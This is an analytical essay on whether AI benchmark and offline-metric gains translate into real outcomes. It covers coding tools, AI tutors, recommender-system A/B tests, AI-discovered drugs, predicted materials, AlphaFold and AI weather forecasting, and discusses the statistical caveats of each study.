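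Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what they can do. Benchmarks can also score models too low. OpenAI notes that some tests are too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change, so a model can fail with a solution that works.

Developers now use these tools heavily. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites a securities filing by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions that month, and the amount of code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. This is good evidence of routine use inside one company, but the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure benefit.

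As a made-up example, suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI writes 90% of the code, it frees at most 27% of the week, and checking that code uses some of the time saved. In principle, AI could write 90% of the code and the engineer could still be slower overall. Similarly, 45 times as much code doesn't mean 45 times as much useful software, because engineers use AI to build things they would otherwise have skipped or built more simply.

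Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool whose code is public. It asked language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, partly because longer contributions are not necessarily more valuable.

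### Tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, had mixed results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) covers eight weeks of teacher-led work with a tutor built on the company's Gemini model. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a year of typical progress and would move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained most, whereas weaker workers gained most in customer support.

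*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the online learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor. Students made small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor, which is unsurprising because they seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at a US university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

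The harm at the university may have come from students letting the tutor do work they would have learned from. Lobentanzer cites a randomised trial that supports this explanation. Students who had used ChatGPT as a study aid scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5% for those who had not. In a similar study of programmers, AI use impaired their understanding of code and their debugging, and did not make them significantly faster on average. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions, which may have kept students working. But the three trials also differed in country, age, subject and length, so the teacher's role is only a plausible explanation.

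### Would newer models do better?

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested in nearly all the medical and software trials. Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024 and published in 2026, and the Kenyan trial was published almost a year after its last patient. Such trials are therefore always likely to be out of date. How much this matters depends on why people failed to benefit.

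More medical knowledge alone would fix little. Without users, the models in Bean's trial already named conditions so well that a perfect model would score only five points higher. GPT-4 also had little room to improve in the experiment with doctors. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models will do better with real users or only widen the gap between how models perform alone and how they perform with users.

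Newer models may also suggest fewer wrong conditions, which would make the choice easier for users, and ask about symptoms that people forget to mention. In the Chinese trial, a small OpenAI model got useful histories from patients, so the missing information in Bean's trial was partly a design problem that developers could have fixed without a better model.

Time spent checking is harder to reduce. Reiter compares the UCLA result with a 2022 study by his student Francesco Moramarco, in which a scribe built on a much weaker language model cut report-writing time by 9%. The time saved barely changed over three years of rapid progress. This is only a rough comparison because the studies involved different doctors and settings, but the result makes sense if doctors still have to read every note. Reiter adds that for clinicians who spend 10% of their time on reports, a 9% cut frees only about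 1% of their time.

The objection is strongest in software. METR measured a 19% slowdown with early-2025 tools but now thinks later tools probably speed developers up, so the 19% figure should not be applied to today's developers. Automated tests may be part of the reason for the change, since they can catch some errors without anyone reading the code. No such test exists for a doctor's note, and it would be a mistake to assume that medicine has improved as much. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants about £3,000 in total, so researchers could cheaply repeat the trial with each new generation of models to check for improvement, at least on written scenarios.

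## Company experiments: offline metrics against live results

Online companies can run an A/B test, their version of a randomised trial, in a few weeks. When a company scores a model with an offline metric and then A/B tests it, the company has both a predicted gain and a measured one, and its records include the changes that failed. These records are the cleanest data available on whether a better test score leads to a better result.

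Companies can't test every proposal on live users. According to *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018), a test usually lasts several weeks, and engineers must first bring the prototype up to production standard. Companies therefore use offline scores to choose the few proposals they test live. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on software that suggests products, films or news, lists the weak or missing correlation between offline and live results as an open problem.

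Companies also choose which comparisons to publish, and they usually measure their own gain, which may not be the user's. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) describes a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug made the results worse. Searches per user went up because people had to search more often to find what they wanted.

### How often a tested idea works

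The usual base rate for online experiments comes from Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's work on them, and several colleagues. About a third of the ideas tested across Microsoft improved their target metric, about a third made no significant difference, and about a third made it worse. Success is rarer in products that teams have already tuned for years. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) lists success rates of about 15% at Bing, 10% at Booking.com and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. These figures cover all kinds of ideas, from new page layouts to new models.

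When success is this rare, many apparent successes are false. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 help. With the usual settings, its tests detect about 80 of those 100, and about 22 of the other 900 appear to help by chance. More than a fifth of the 102 apparent successes would be false.

The companies' success rates are far below the 81% for published medical trials. This is probably partly because the companies count every test, whereas many failed medical trials are never published, and partly because A/B tests are cheap enough for companies to try weak ideas.

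### Booking.com's 23 comparisons

The best-known comparison of offline and live gains comes from the travel site Booking.com. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) examined 23 pairs of models, each consisting of a model that had already proved its value in an A/B test and a possible replacement. The offline metric was AUROC for classifiers. For ranking models, it was mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right item comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. The live result was the change in a business metric, such as the share of visitors who book, when the two models ran against each other.

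Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between the offline gain and the business gain. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship in which both gains rise together, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. With only 23 pairs, the standard approximation gives a 90% confidence interval from about −0.44 to 0.26. The data rule out a strong positive relationship among these models, but not a weak one.

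Bernardi and colleagues suggest four reasons for the result, but 23 pairs are too few to distinguish between them. One is that the existing model may already provide most of the possible value. If it identifies nearly every visitor travelling with children, a better model can add little.

There may also be too few users who see a difference. In *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides on the paper, Motohashi (2019) gives the example of a model that is right 80% of the time. Its replacement corrects half of the errors but makes new ones in 5% of cases, so it is right 85% of the time. The two models disagree in only 15% of cases, and only the visitors in those cases can respond differently. Booking.com limits such tests to these visitors so that the others don't dilute the effect, but it then takes almost seven times as long to collect the same number of visitors.

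The offline metric may be only a proxy for what the company wants. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. Visitors clicked more, presumably to compare them, but the number of near-identical options overwhelmed them and bookings suffered. Clicks usually go with bookings, but a model optimized heavily for clicks can increase them without increasing bookings.

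The fourth and most speculative explanation is that people may dislike predictions that are too accurate. The example is a program that recommended destinations, and Data Science Central describes the effect as unsettling to customers.

Offline metrics also usually leave out response speed. *150 successful machine learning models*, a blog summary of the paper, describes an experiment in which Booking.com deliberately slowed its service. Increasing the delay by about 30% reduced conversion, the share of visitors who book, by about 0.5%. A slightly more accurate but slower model could therefore lose money.

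### Metrics that predict better

Other companies have found much closer agreement, mostly when the offline metric measured the same thing as the live result. The image-sharing site Pinterest compared offline predictions with A/B results for several past changes to its ranking model. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports that the offline metric was "extremely predictive" of how often users enlarged an image or clicked through to its source, but predicted poorly how often they saved one, which is the main measure Pinterest uses to judge its ranking. The company used the offline metric as a sanity check and still ran an A/B test on every change.

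Amazon's results are the strongest evidence against the Booking.com finding. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested 36 offline metrics on 114 pairs of models that rank search results. Guessing would pick the model that led to more purchases half the time. The best metrics picked it in 107 of the 114 pairs (94%), and in 98 of the 101 pairs (97%) where the live difference was statistically significant.

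The choice of metric made a large difference even though all 36 used purchase data. Metrics that counted actual purchases were right in 90% to 94% of all pairs. Metrics that used an estimated probability of purchase, adjusted for the product's position on the page, were right in only 62% to 75%. A company that had chosen these more sophisticated metrics might have concluded that offline tests were barely worth running.

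Amazon's 97% is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. First, its metrics had to predict only which model was better, while Booking.com's had to predict by how much. Second, Amazon used interleaving instead of A/B tests. Interleaving merges the two models' rankings into one list, shows it to a user and checks which model's products the user buys. This is far more sensitive than an A/B test, which is why 101 of the 114 differences were significant. But it measures which model's suggestions people prefer when they see both, not whether the shop sells more in total.

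A metric can do better still if it includes revenue. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, selects advertisements in stages. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports how well four offline metrics tracked revenue in the company's live tests of different models. The paper's own metric divides the expected revenue from the model's top two advertisements by the revenue from the two the full system ranks highest. The table gives R², the share of the variation in live revenue that a straight-line fit accounts for.

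| Offline metric | What it rewards | R², first selection stage | R², second selection stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue-weighted | Choosing the advertisements worth most | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| NDCG | Putting the right advertisements near the top | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Recall | Including the right advertisements anywhere in the selection | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| OPA | Putting pairs of advertisements in the right order | 0.26 | 0.14 |

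In the second stage, offline results measured with OPA had almost no link to live results, while those measured with the revenue-weighted metric had a very close one. The researchers think every metric except OPA did worse in the first stage because more models choose advertisements in parallel there, so the other models can offset or mask a change in any one of them. They designed the revenue-weighted metric themselves and tested it on their own system. However, the company also used it to choose model sizes and divide computing power between services, and revenue rose by a combined 5.1%, which is better evidence than a good fit to past data.

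The German online retailer OTTO tried a way to find useful offline metrics that took less work. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, trained a single model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. In 2024 they gave each of five random groups of users a different setting for two weeks, covering about 26.5 million impressions (occasions when a user saw a recommendation). Their offline metric for clicks was recall, the share of cases in which the item a user clicked next was among the model's top 20. A setting with 1% higher recall had a click rate about 0.9% higher, but the share of clicks that led to an order was about 0.2% lower. A combined metric for clicks and orders predicted the number of units sold.

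OTTO's test covered 26.5 million impressions, but the offline metrics took only five different values, so the evidence is weaker than the number of impressions suggests. All five values came from the same model, so the test shows that a metric can rank settings of one model, but not that it can compare an old model with a new one of a different design, which is the choice companies usually face.

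All these methods share a problem, which is that the logs contain users' reactions only to what the old model showed them. If a new model would recommend something the old one never did, nobody knows whether users would have clicked. Criteo, an advertising company, tries to correct for this by giving each logged click a weight:

weight = chance that the new model makes this recommendation ÷ chance that the old model made it

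If the new model would make a recommendation three times as often as the old one, each logged click on it counts three times. Recommendations that the old model hardly ever made get enormous weights, so a few lucky clicks can dominate the estimate. The usual remedy is to cap the weights, but this undervalues the recommendations that the new model makes much more often than the old one. For one test, Gilotte and colleagues looked for a cap that would let them detect a 1% gain. The estimate was stable enough only with a cap below about 100, but they could guarantee a small enough bias only with a cap above 10²³.

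They then tried to correct for the effect of the cap. An invented example in their paper shows how a single correction for all users can go wrong. Registered customers are 10% of visitors and worth 10 each, and everyone else is worth 1, so the average is 1.9. A new model raises the value of registered customers to 12, and the true average to 2.1. If the cap removes 30% of the weight for registered customers and none for the others, the corrected estimate is 1.8, below the current 1.9, so the company rejects a model that would have helped. Correcting separately for each situation avoids most of this error.

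Gilotte and colleagues compared these methods on 39 past A/B tests with hundreds of billions of recommendations. With capping alone, the correlation between predicted and measured gains was −0.15, and the method would have missed 64% of the real improvements. With the separate corrections, the correlation rose to 0.49 and the share missed fell to 16%. Only 56% of the improvements this best method predicted were real, but they consider that error less serious, because a wrongly predicted improvement leads to one unsuccessful A/B test, whereas a company that discards a good model never finds out.

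Booking.com's correlation is almost the same as Criteo's worst one, and Criteo raised its correlation from −0.15 to 0.49 by changing only the offline metric, with the same models and live results. So poor offline metrics probably explain some of the weak correlations in this field. But even Criteo's best method left most of the variation unexplained, and its correlation of 0.49 had a margin of about 0.13 either way.

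### Small improvements and first introductions

The evidence appears to support opposite conclusions because it covers different kinds of project. The finding that offline gains predict little comes mostly from small improvements to models that already work, while the finding that machine learning projects are worthwhile comes mostly from cases where a company first uses a model where it had used a simple rule or nothing.

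*Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Abdool and colleagues, 2018) reports that Airbnb, the home-rental site, first ranked homes with a hand-written formula. Replacing the formula with a machine-learned model produced one of the largest increases in bookings in the company's history. More successes followed, then long runs of tests with no effect. The team's first neural network, which used the same inputs and training goal as the model it was meant to replace, made no difference to bookings.

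Later versions did better. The breakthrough came when the team trained the network directly on its offline metric, NDCG, which is higher when the home a guest booked appears nearer the top of the list. Both NDCG and bookings rose across the models Airbnb launched, and Haldar and colleagues call the result one of the company's most effective uses of machine learning. This record leaves out models that weren't good enough to launch, and the team says failed attempts outnumbered successful ones.

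One of those failures had the same problem with proxies as Booking.com's similar hotels. Bookings are rare, and guests who spend longer on a home's page are more likely to book, so the team trained a model to predict long views as well as bookings. In the live test, long views rose sharply but bookings did not change. Some of the homes that attracted long views were expensive, had hard-to-follow descriptions, or were odd or funny. Haldar and colleagues also found that three quite different models had similar offline scores but favoured different homes, so models with similar scores may still produce different results for guests or hosts.

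Jannach and Jugovac found the same pattern across many companies. Studies that measured sales directly usually reported gains of 1% to 5%, which is a lot of money for a large shop. The biggest gains came from comparisons with a weak alternative or none. Sales at a DVD retailer were 35% higher with recommendations than without them. On one part of eBay's site, a new method raised the value of goods sold by almost 500%. A later method raised revenue by 6% compared with a model that staff had already tuned. Academic researchers mostly compare very similar algorithms on stored data, and Jannach and Jugovac think it is hard to say whether the tiny gains found this way are worth anything to a business.

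Netflix estimates that its recommendations and personalisation are worth more than $1 billion a year, though it hasn't explained in detail how it calculated this. It also ran a public contest, the Netflix Prize, to predict film ratings more accurately, but never used the winning method, because it was unclear whether the extra accuracy would justify the engineering work. Its researchers have said that offline experiments are not "as highly predictive of A/B test outcomes as we would like".

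A simple calculation shows why these results need not contradict each other. Suppose the offline metric predicts bookings perfectly, with every 0.01 gain in AUROC raising them by 0.25%. A first model that raises AUROC from 0.60 to 0.80 then increases bookings by 5%, which any large site would notice. Later models differ much less from one another. If their AUROC gains have a standard deviation of 0.004, their true effects on bookings have a standard deviation of 0.1%. If the random error in each A/B test has a standard deviation of about 0.5%, the correlation between offline and measured gains will be only about 0.2, which is consistent with Booking.com's data. In this example, the offline metric is as good for the later models as for the first, but their effects are too small for the tests to measure well.

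Live gains probably also shrink as offline scores rise. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) tested 11 recommendation methods in six simulated environments, where live performance could be measured without a company's help. Offline and live performance were correlated, but further offline gains brought smaller and smaller live gains. This fits what happened at Airbnb, though simulated users behave only as researchers program them to.

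Most of the evidence that machine learning projects produce gains comes from projects that succeeded, so it is weaker than it looks. According to the blog summary of the Booking.com paper, machine learning projects there tended to return more than other successful projects. That comparison leaves out failed projects, with or without machine learning, so it doesn't show what a company should expect from a new one. A company is also unlikely to write a paper about a first recommender that achieved nothing, so the typical gain of 1% to 5% is probably too high for first attempts in general.

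Some measured gains may also not be gains for the company as a whole. In one test at Google News, better recommendations attracted more clicks but took them from other parts of the page, so total clicks did not rise. Other changes can also matter more than a better model. Jannach and Jugovac describe a news site where a better algorithm raised the click rate by 35%, while changing the size and position of the recommendation box raised it by 100%.

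## Scientific predictions put to the test: drugs, materials, weather and mathematics

An online shop learns within weeks whether a better offline score has increased sales. In science, the wait depends on the field. Meteorologists can check a hurricane forecast after five days, but a company that designs a drug with AI may need a decade to find out whether the drug helps patients.

### Drugs that do well in Phase I and no better than usual in Phase II

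A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I tests it in usually 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose and see how the body absorbs and clears it. Phase II tests whether it seems to work in up to several hundred patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group, and regulators rely mainly on that result.

Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, made the best-known count of how AI drugs fare. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 drugs and vaccines that had entered trials since 2015. They reported success rates of 80–90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. The counts behind those percentages, which *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* repeats, are small. The table gives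 a 95% interval for each rate.

| Phase | Successes among AI drugs | Rate | 95% interval | Industry averages in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68–97% | 40–65%, or about 70% |
| II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | 29%, 33% or about 40% |

Four successes in ten could come from a true success rate well below the industry average or from one twice that average. PitchBook, an investment-data firm, compared the 40% with an industry average of 29% and counted it as an improvement, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. But if the true rate were 29%, ten drugs would produce four or more successes about a third of the time. By the standard formula, confirming a rise from 29% to 40% would take about 140 completed Phase II programmes.

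The Phase I result is better supported, though how well depends on the success rate it is compared with. If the true rate were 50%, 21 or more successes in 24 would happen about once in 7,000 attempts. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) repeats the FDA's rule of thumb that about 70% of drugs move on from Phase I. At that rate, 21 or more successes would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

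The average for all drugs may also be the wrong comparison. Jayatunga and colleagues included existing drugs for which AI had found a new use, and a drug that doctors already prescribe is much less likely to fail a safety trial. About half of the studies were in cancer. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and on chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems.

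The outcomes themselves are uncertain. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that many came from company disclosures, and that companies use "AI-discovered" for anything from one AI-assisted step to a whole discovery process. A company that drops a drug can also avoid calling it a failure. Exscientia, a British firm that designed drugs with AI, dropped a cancer drug in 2023 before its trial had produced data, and MedCity News (2023) reports that the company did not call this a failure. In a set of ten drugs, reclassifying one changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

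Jayatunga and colleagues wrote the study at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises drug companies on AI, among other things. BCG therefore has some interest in a favourable result, but the study's Phase II figure is disappointing for the industry, and later counts are consistent with it.

### Why the advantage stops at Phase II

The usual explanation is that the two phases test different things. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes Phase I as mainly a test of whether the molecule is safe and stays in the body long enough to act. Phase II tests the target, that is, whether blocking a particular protein will change the course of a disease. Santoro (2026), in ProMarket, adds that chemistry has firm rules and large amounts of data, whereas researchers only partly understand the causes of most diseases. A model can learn to predict liver toxicity from thousands of measured molecules,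 but it has far fewer examples of targets that worked in patients.

Bender's rival explanation is that AI companies chose easier molecules and would have done well in Phase I anyway. Testing this would require comparing AI drugs with conventional drugs aimed at the same targets, but Jayatunga and colleagues used historical averages instead.

AI has had uneven results in choosing drug targets. BenevolentAI, a London company, used software that searches a knowledge graph, a network of facts extracted from the scientific literature. The software picked a group of enzymes as a cause of itch and inflammation, and the company designed an eczema cream to block them. In a trial with 91 adults, the cream was safe but reduced neither symptom. MedCity News (2026) describes data suggesting that the molecule worked as designed but the target was wrong.

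In January 2020 the same kind of search had identified baricitinib, an arthritis pill made by Eli Lilly, as a possible treatment for covid-19. Britain's RECOVERY trial, with about 8,000 hospital patients, later confirmed that it helped: 12% of those given baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those without it. This is the clearest case of an AI suggestion leading to a measured improvement in a final outcome, in this case survival. The drug already existed, doctors knew its safe dose, and large covid-19 trials were ready to test it.

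A higher pass rate in Phase I helps less than it might seem to. Santoro reports BCG's estimate that the chance of an AI drug reaching the market roughly doubles, from 5–10% to 9–18%, if Phase III success rates stay at their historical level. The trial cost per successful drug falls much less. Santoro puts the average cost of a trial at about $4 million in Phase I, $13 million in Phase II and $20 million or more in Phase III. As an illustration, assume that 100 conventional drugs and 100 AI drugs enter trials, that half of the conventional drugs and 87.5% of the AI drugs pass Phase I, and that 40% of the remaining drugs in each group pass Phase II. With Phase III at $20 million, total trial spending per drug that enters Phase III would be about $73 million for the conventional drugs and $64 million for the AI drugs, a saving of about 12%.

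| | Conventional | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Phase II | 50 | about 88 |
| Enter Phase III | 20 | 35 |
| Total cost of trials | $1.45 billion | $2.24 billion |
| Cost per drug entering Phase III | $72.5 million | $64 million |

The number of drugs that reach Phase III rises by 75%, but the trial cost for each one falls by only 12%, because most of the extra drugs that pass Phase I then fail a more expensive trial. Phase III often costs far more than $20 million, which would shrink the saving further. These calculations leave out the cost of finding the molecule, which AI does appear to reduce.

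Later counts have not settled the Phase II question. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a count of programmes at small drug companies over the latest three years, based on a vetted list instead of companies' own labels. AI programmes succeeded 75% of the time in Phase I, well above comparable programmes without AI, but did about as well as those programmes in Phase II. Too few had finished Phase III to analyse. Most of the AI programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target, so the results are little evidence of AI's ability to choose targets. Across the industry, IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that development times grew longer in 2025.

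Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues presented another count, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. According to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, they counted 117 drugs from 63 companies, of which 60 had completed Phase I and only eight had completed Phase II. The 2024 study counted ten that had completed Phase II, so the two groups must have defined either the drugs or the end of the phase differently. Completing a phase also doesn't mean that a drug succeeded in it, and nobody yet has close to 140 Phase II results.

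### Rentosertib

The drug with the most complete record is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis from Insilico Medicine, a company listed in Hong Kong. The disease progressively scars the lungs, and according to PharmaVoice, patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, even with existing drugs. One of Insilico's AI programs picked out a protein called TNIK, which passes on signals that lead to scarring, and another generated molecules that would fit into TNIK and block it. Santoro reports that, according to the company, going from choosing the target to having a candidate ready for safety tests took about 18 months and $2.6 million, compared with four to six years by older methods.

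*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported the first test of whether the drug works in patients. The trial randomly assigned 71 people at 22 Chinese sites to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, with about 18 people in each group. Its main outcome was safety, but most attention went to a secondary outcome, forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. People with the disease typically lose roughly 200 mL a year, so a real gain of that size would matter.

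The evidence for the drug is thin. The 95% interval for the high-dose group ran from 10.9 to 185.9 mL. If the placebo average was about equally uncertain, the 119 mL difference between the groups has an interval of about −5 to 242 mL, which just includes zero. The difference also comes from the best of three doses, and picking the best of several small groups tends to exaggerate the effect. Only 67% of the high-dose group completed the treatment, against 88% on placebo. IntuitionLabs reports that seven patients stopped because of liver problems, four of whom were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease. Xu and colleagues concluded that the drug was safe and well tolerated and deserved larger trials. It certainly deserves larger trials, but its safety is less clear.

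The American company Recursion ran a Phase II trial of its drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Lesions shrank in 50% of high-dose patients and 28% of those on placebo. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025 after the effect did not hold up over a longer period.

Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced the larger trial in July. About 320 patients in China are to receive the drug or a comparison treatment for 52 weeks. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient in the trial had received a dose and called it the world's first Phase III trial of a drug from generative AI. Whether it was first depends on how such drugs are defined, because Generate:Biomedicines, an American company, had started a Phase III trial of an AI-engineered asthma antibody in December 2025. Santoro expected the first real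 evidence from Phase III by the end of 2026, but the rentosertib trial cannot provide it before late 2027 because each patient is treated for a year.

As of 18 November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI listed no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, with a decision due in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) also found no approved AI drug as of October.

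An approval for zasocitinib would be good news for patients but would reveal little about AI's weak point, choosing targets. Doctors already prescribe drugs that block the same proteins as zasocitinib and the asthma antibody, so in both cases the developers were improving on an idea that had already worked in people. Rentosertib is a riskier bet because no approved drug acts on TNIK, so its Phase III result will be better evidence of whether AI can choose targets.

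### Crystals predicted, and crystals made

In November 2023 *Nature* published two papers about new materials on the same day. The first, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, by Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described GNoME, a system that proposes crystal structures and predicts whether they are stable. A crystal counts as stable here if its calculated energy is lower than that of any mixture of other known compounds with the same elements. GNoME added about 381,000 stable crystals to the roughly 48,000 already known.

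Researchers checked these predictions with a standard calculation from quantum physics and did not test most of them in a laboratory. Merchant and colleagues reported that other groups had independently made 736 of the structures. Dividing 736 by 381,000 gives 0.2%, but like the 2% from intensive care, this is not a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the predicted structures. The 736 do show that some predictions describe real substances.

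In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the list of predicted crystals and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. More than 18,000 of the crystals, about 5%, contain scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes them impractical for almost any use. Many others are small variations on known compounds.

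The second paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, went further by reporting the synthesis of materials at A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley, California. Robots there mix and heat powders to a recipe that software proposes. Other software identifies the product from its X-ray pattern, and if the recipe has failed, the system tries a new one. As first published, the paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

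Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) then went through the products one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The automated reading of X-ray patterns was unreliable, so the software reported successes that an experienced chemist would have questioned. The predictions also assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, whereas in real crystals two similar elements often share positions at random. About two thirds of the "new" compounds were probably known materials of this disordered kind. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. It holds up reasonably well as a demonstration, since the robots did make and test samples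 around the clock, but the claim about new materials does not hold up.

A similar problem came up with Microsoft's MatterGen, which designs crystals to have a chosen property. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, made one of its proposals, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. They had asked for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and measured 169. Juelsholt (2025) replied in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that chemists had already made the compound in 1972 and that it was in MatterGen's training data. This is leakage, as the term is used for medical models. MatterGen did find a material with roughly the right property, but the experiment was a poor test of whether it can find a new one.

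None of these papers tracks a predicted material through to a battery, a chip or any other product. Knowing that a material is stable doesn't tell chemists whether it is cheap, durable and possible to manufacture in bulk, which they also need to know when looking for a better battery material.

### Protein structures

AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It had an unusually good test in a contest called CASP. Every two years, the organisers collect protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and ask modellers to predict them. This is a prospective evaluation, because the answers cannot be in anyone's training data. At the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's predictions were often about as accurate as experiments, and in 2022 DeepMind released free predictions for about 200 million proteins.

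Biologists took up AlphaFold quickly, partly because many had been waiting for protein structures that could each take months or years of laboratory work. DeepMind's own anniversary account, *AlphaFold: Five years of impact* (2025), cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, in which researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures than others. This is an intermediate outcome, and a surprising one, because predictions might have been expected to replace experiments. Predicted shapes help researchers interpret experimental data, which may explain the higher output. But scientists chose whether to use AlphaFold, and those who did may already have been more productive.

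Researchers often look for new drugs by docking, in which a computer tries to fit millions of molecules into a model of a protein. AlphaFold's predicted structures had done poorly when researchers used them to recover known drugs. In a careful experiment, *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery*, Lyu, Kapolka and colleagues (2024) tried them on new molecules instead. They docked large libraries into both the predicted and the experimental structures of two brain receptors, then made and tested hundreds of the best candidates. A high share of these bound to the receptors, and the share was about the same for both kinds of structure. This is a rare case in which a retrospective test, here the recovery of known drugs, was too pessimistic.

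Finding a molecule that binds is a very early step in drug development. Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to develop medicines using AlphaFold. IntuitionLabs reports that Isomorphic raised $600 million in 2025 and another $2.1 billion in May 2026, but had not named a drug candidate or given one to a patient by the end of July. Isomorphic's chief executive predicted trials by the end of 2025, and later moved the date to the end of 2026.

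There is strong evidence that AlphaFold is accurate and widely used, and moderate evidence that it increases laboratory output, but no one has measured an effect on patients. Knowing a protein's structure helps researchers design a drug molecule, but most drugs fail for other reasons.

### Weather

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, while conventional models solve the equations of physics step by step on a supercomputer. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) introduced DeepMind's GraphCast, which was trained on weather records from 1979 to 2017 and tested on 2018. It beat the leading conventional model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, height and forecast length.

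There was good reason to doubt that this would carry over to live forecasting, because the records used to train such models are cleaned-up reconstructions that include observations that arrived too late for a live forecast. Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2024) at ECMWF tested this in *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* by starting a model from the Chinese company Huawei with the data that forecasters have at the time. Its accuracy was comparable to that of ECMWF's own model, though its forecasts were too smooth and underestimated the strength of tropical storms. In February 2025 ECMWF began running its own AI model as a regular service alongside the conventional one, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including tropical storm tracks.

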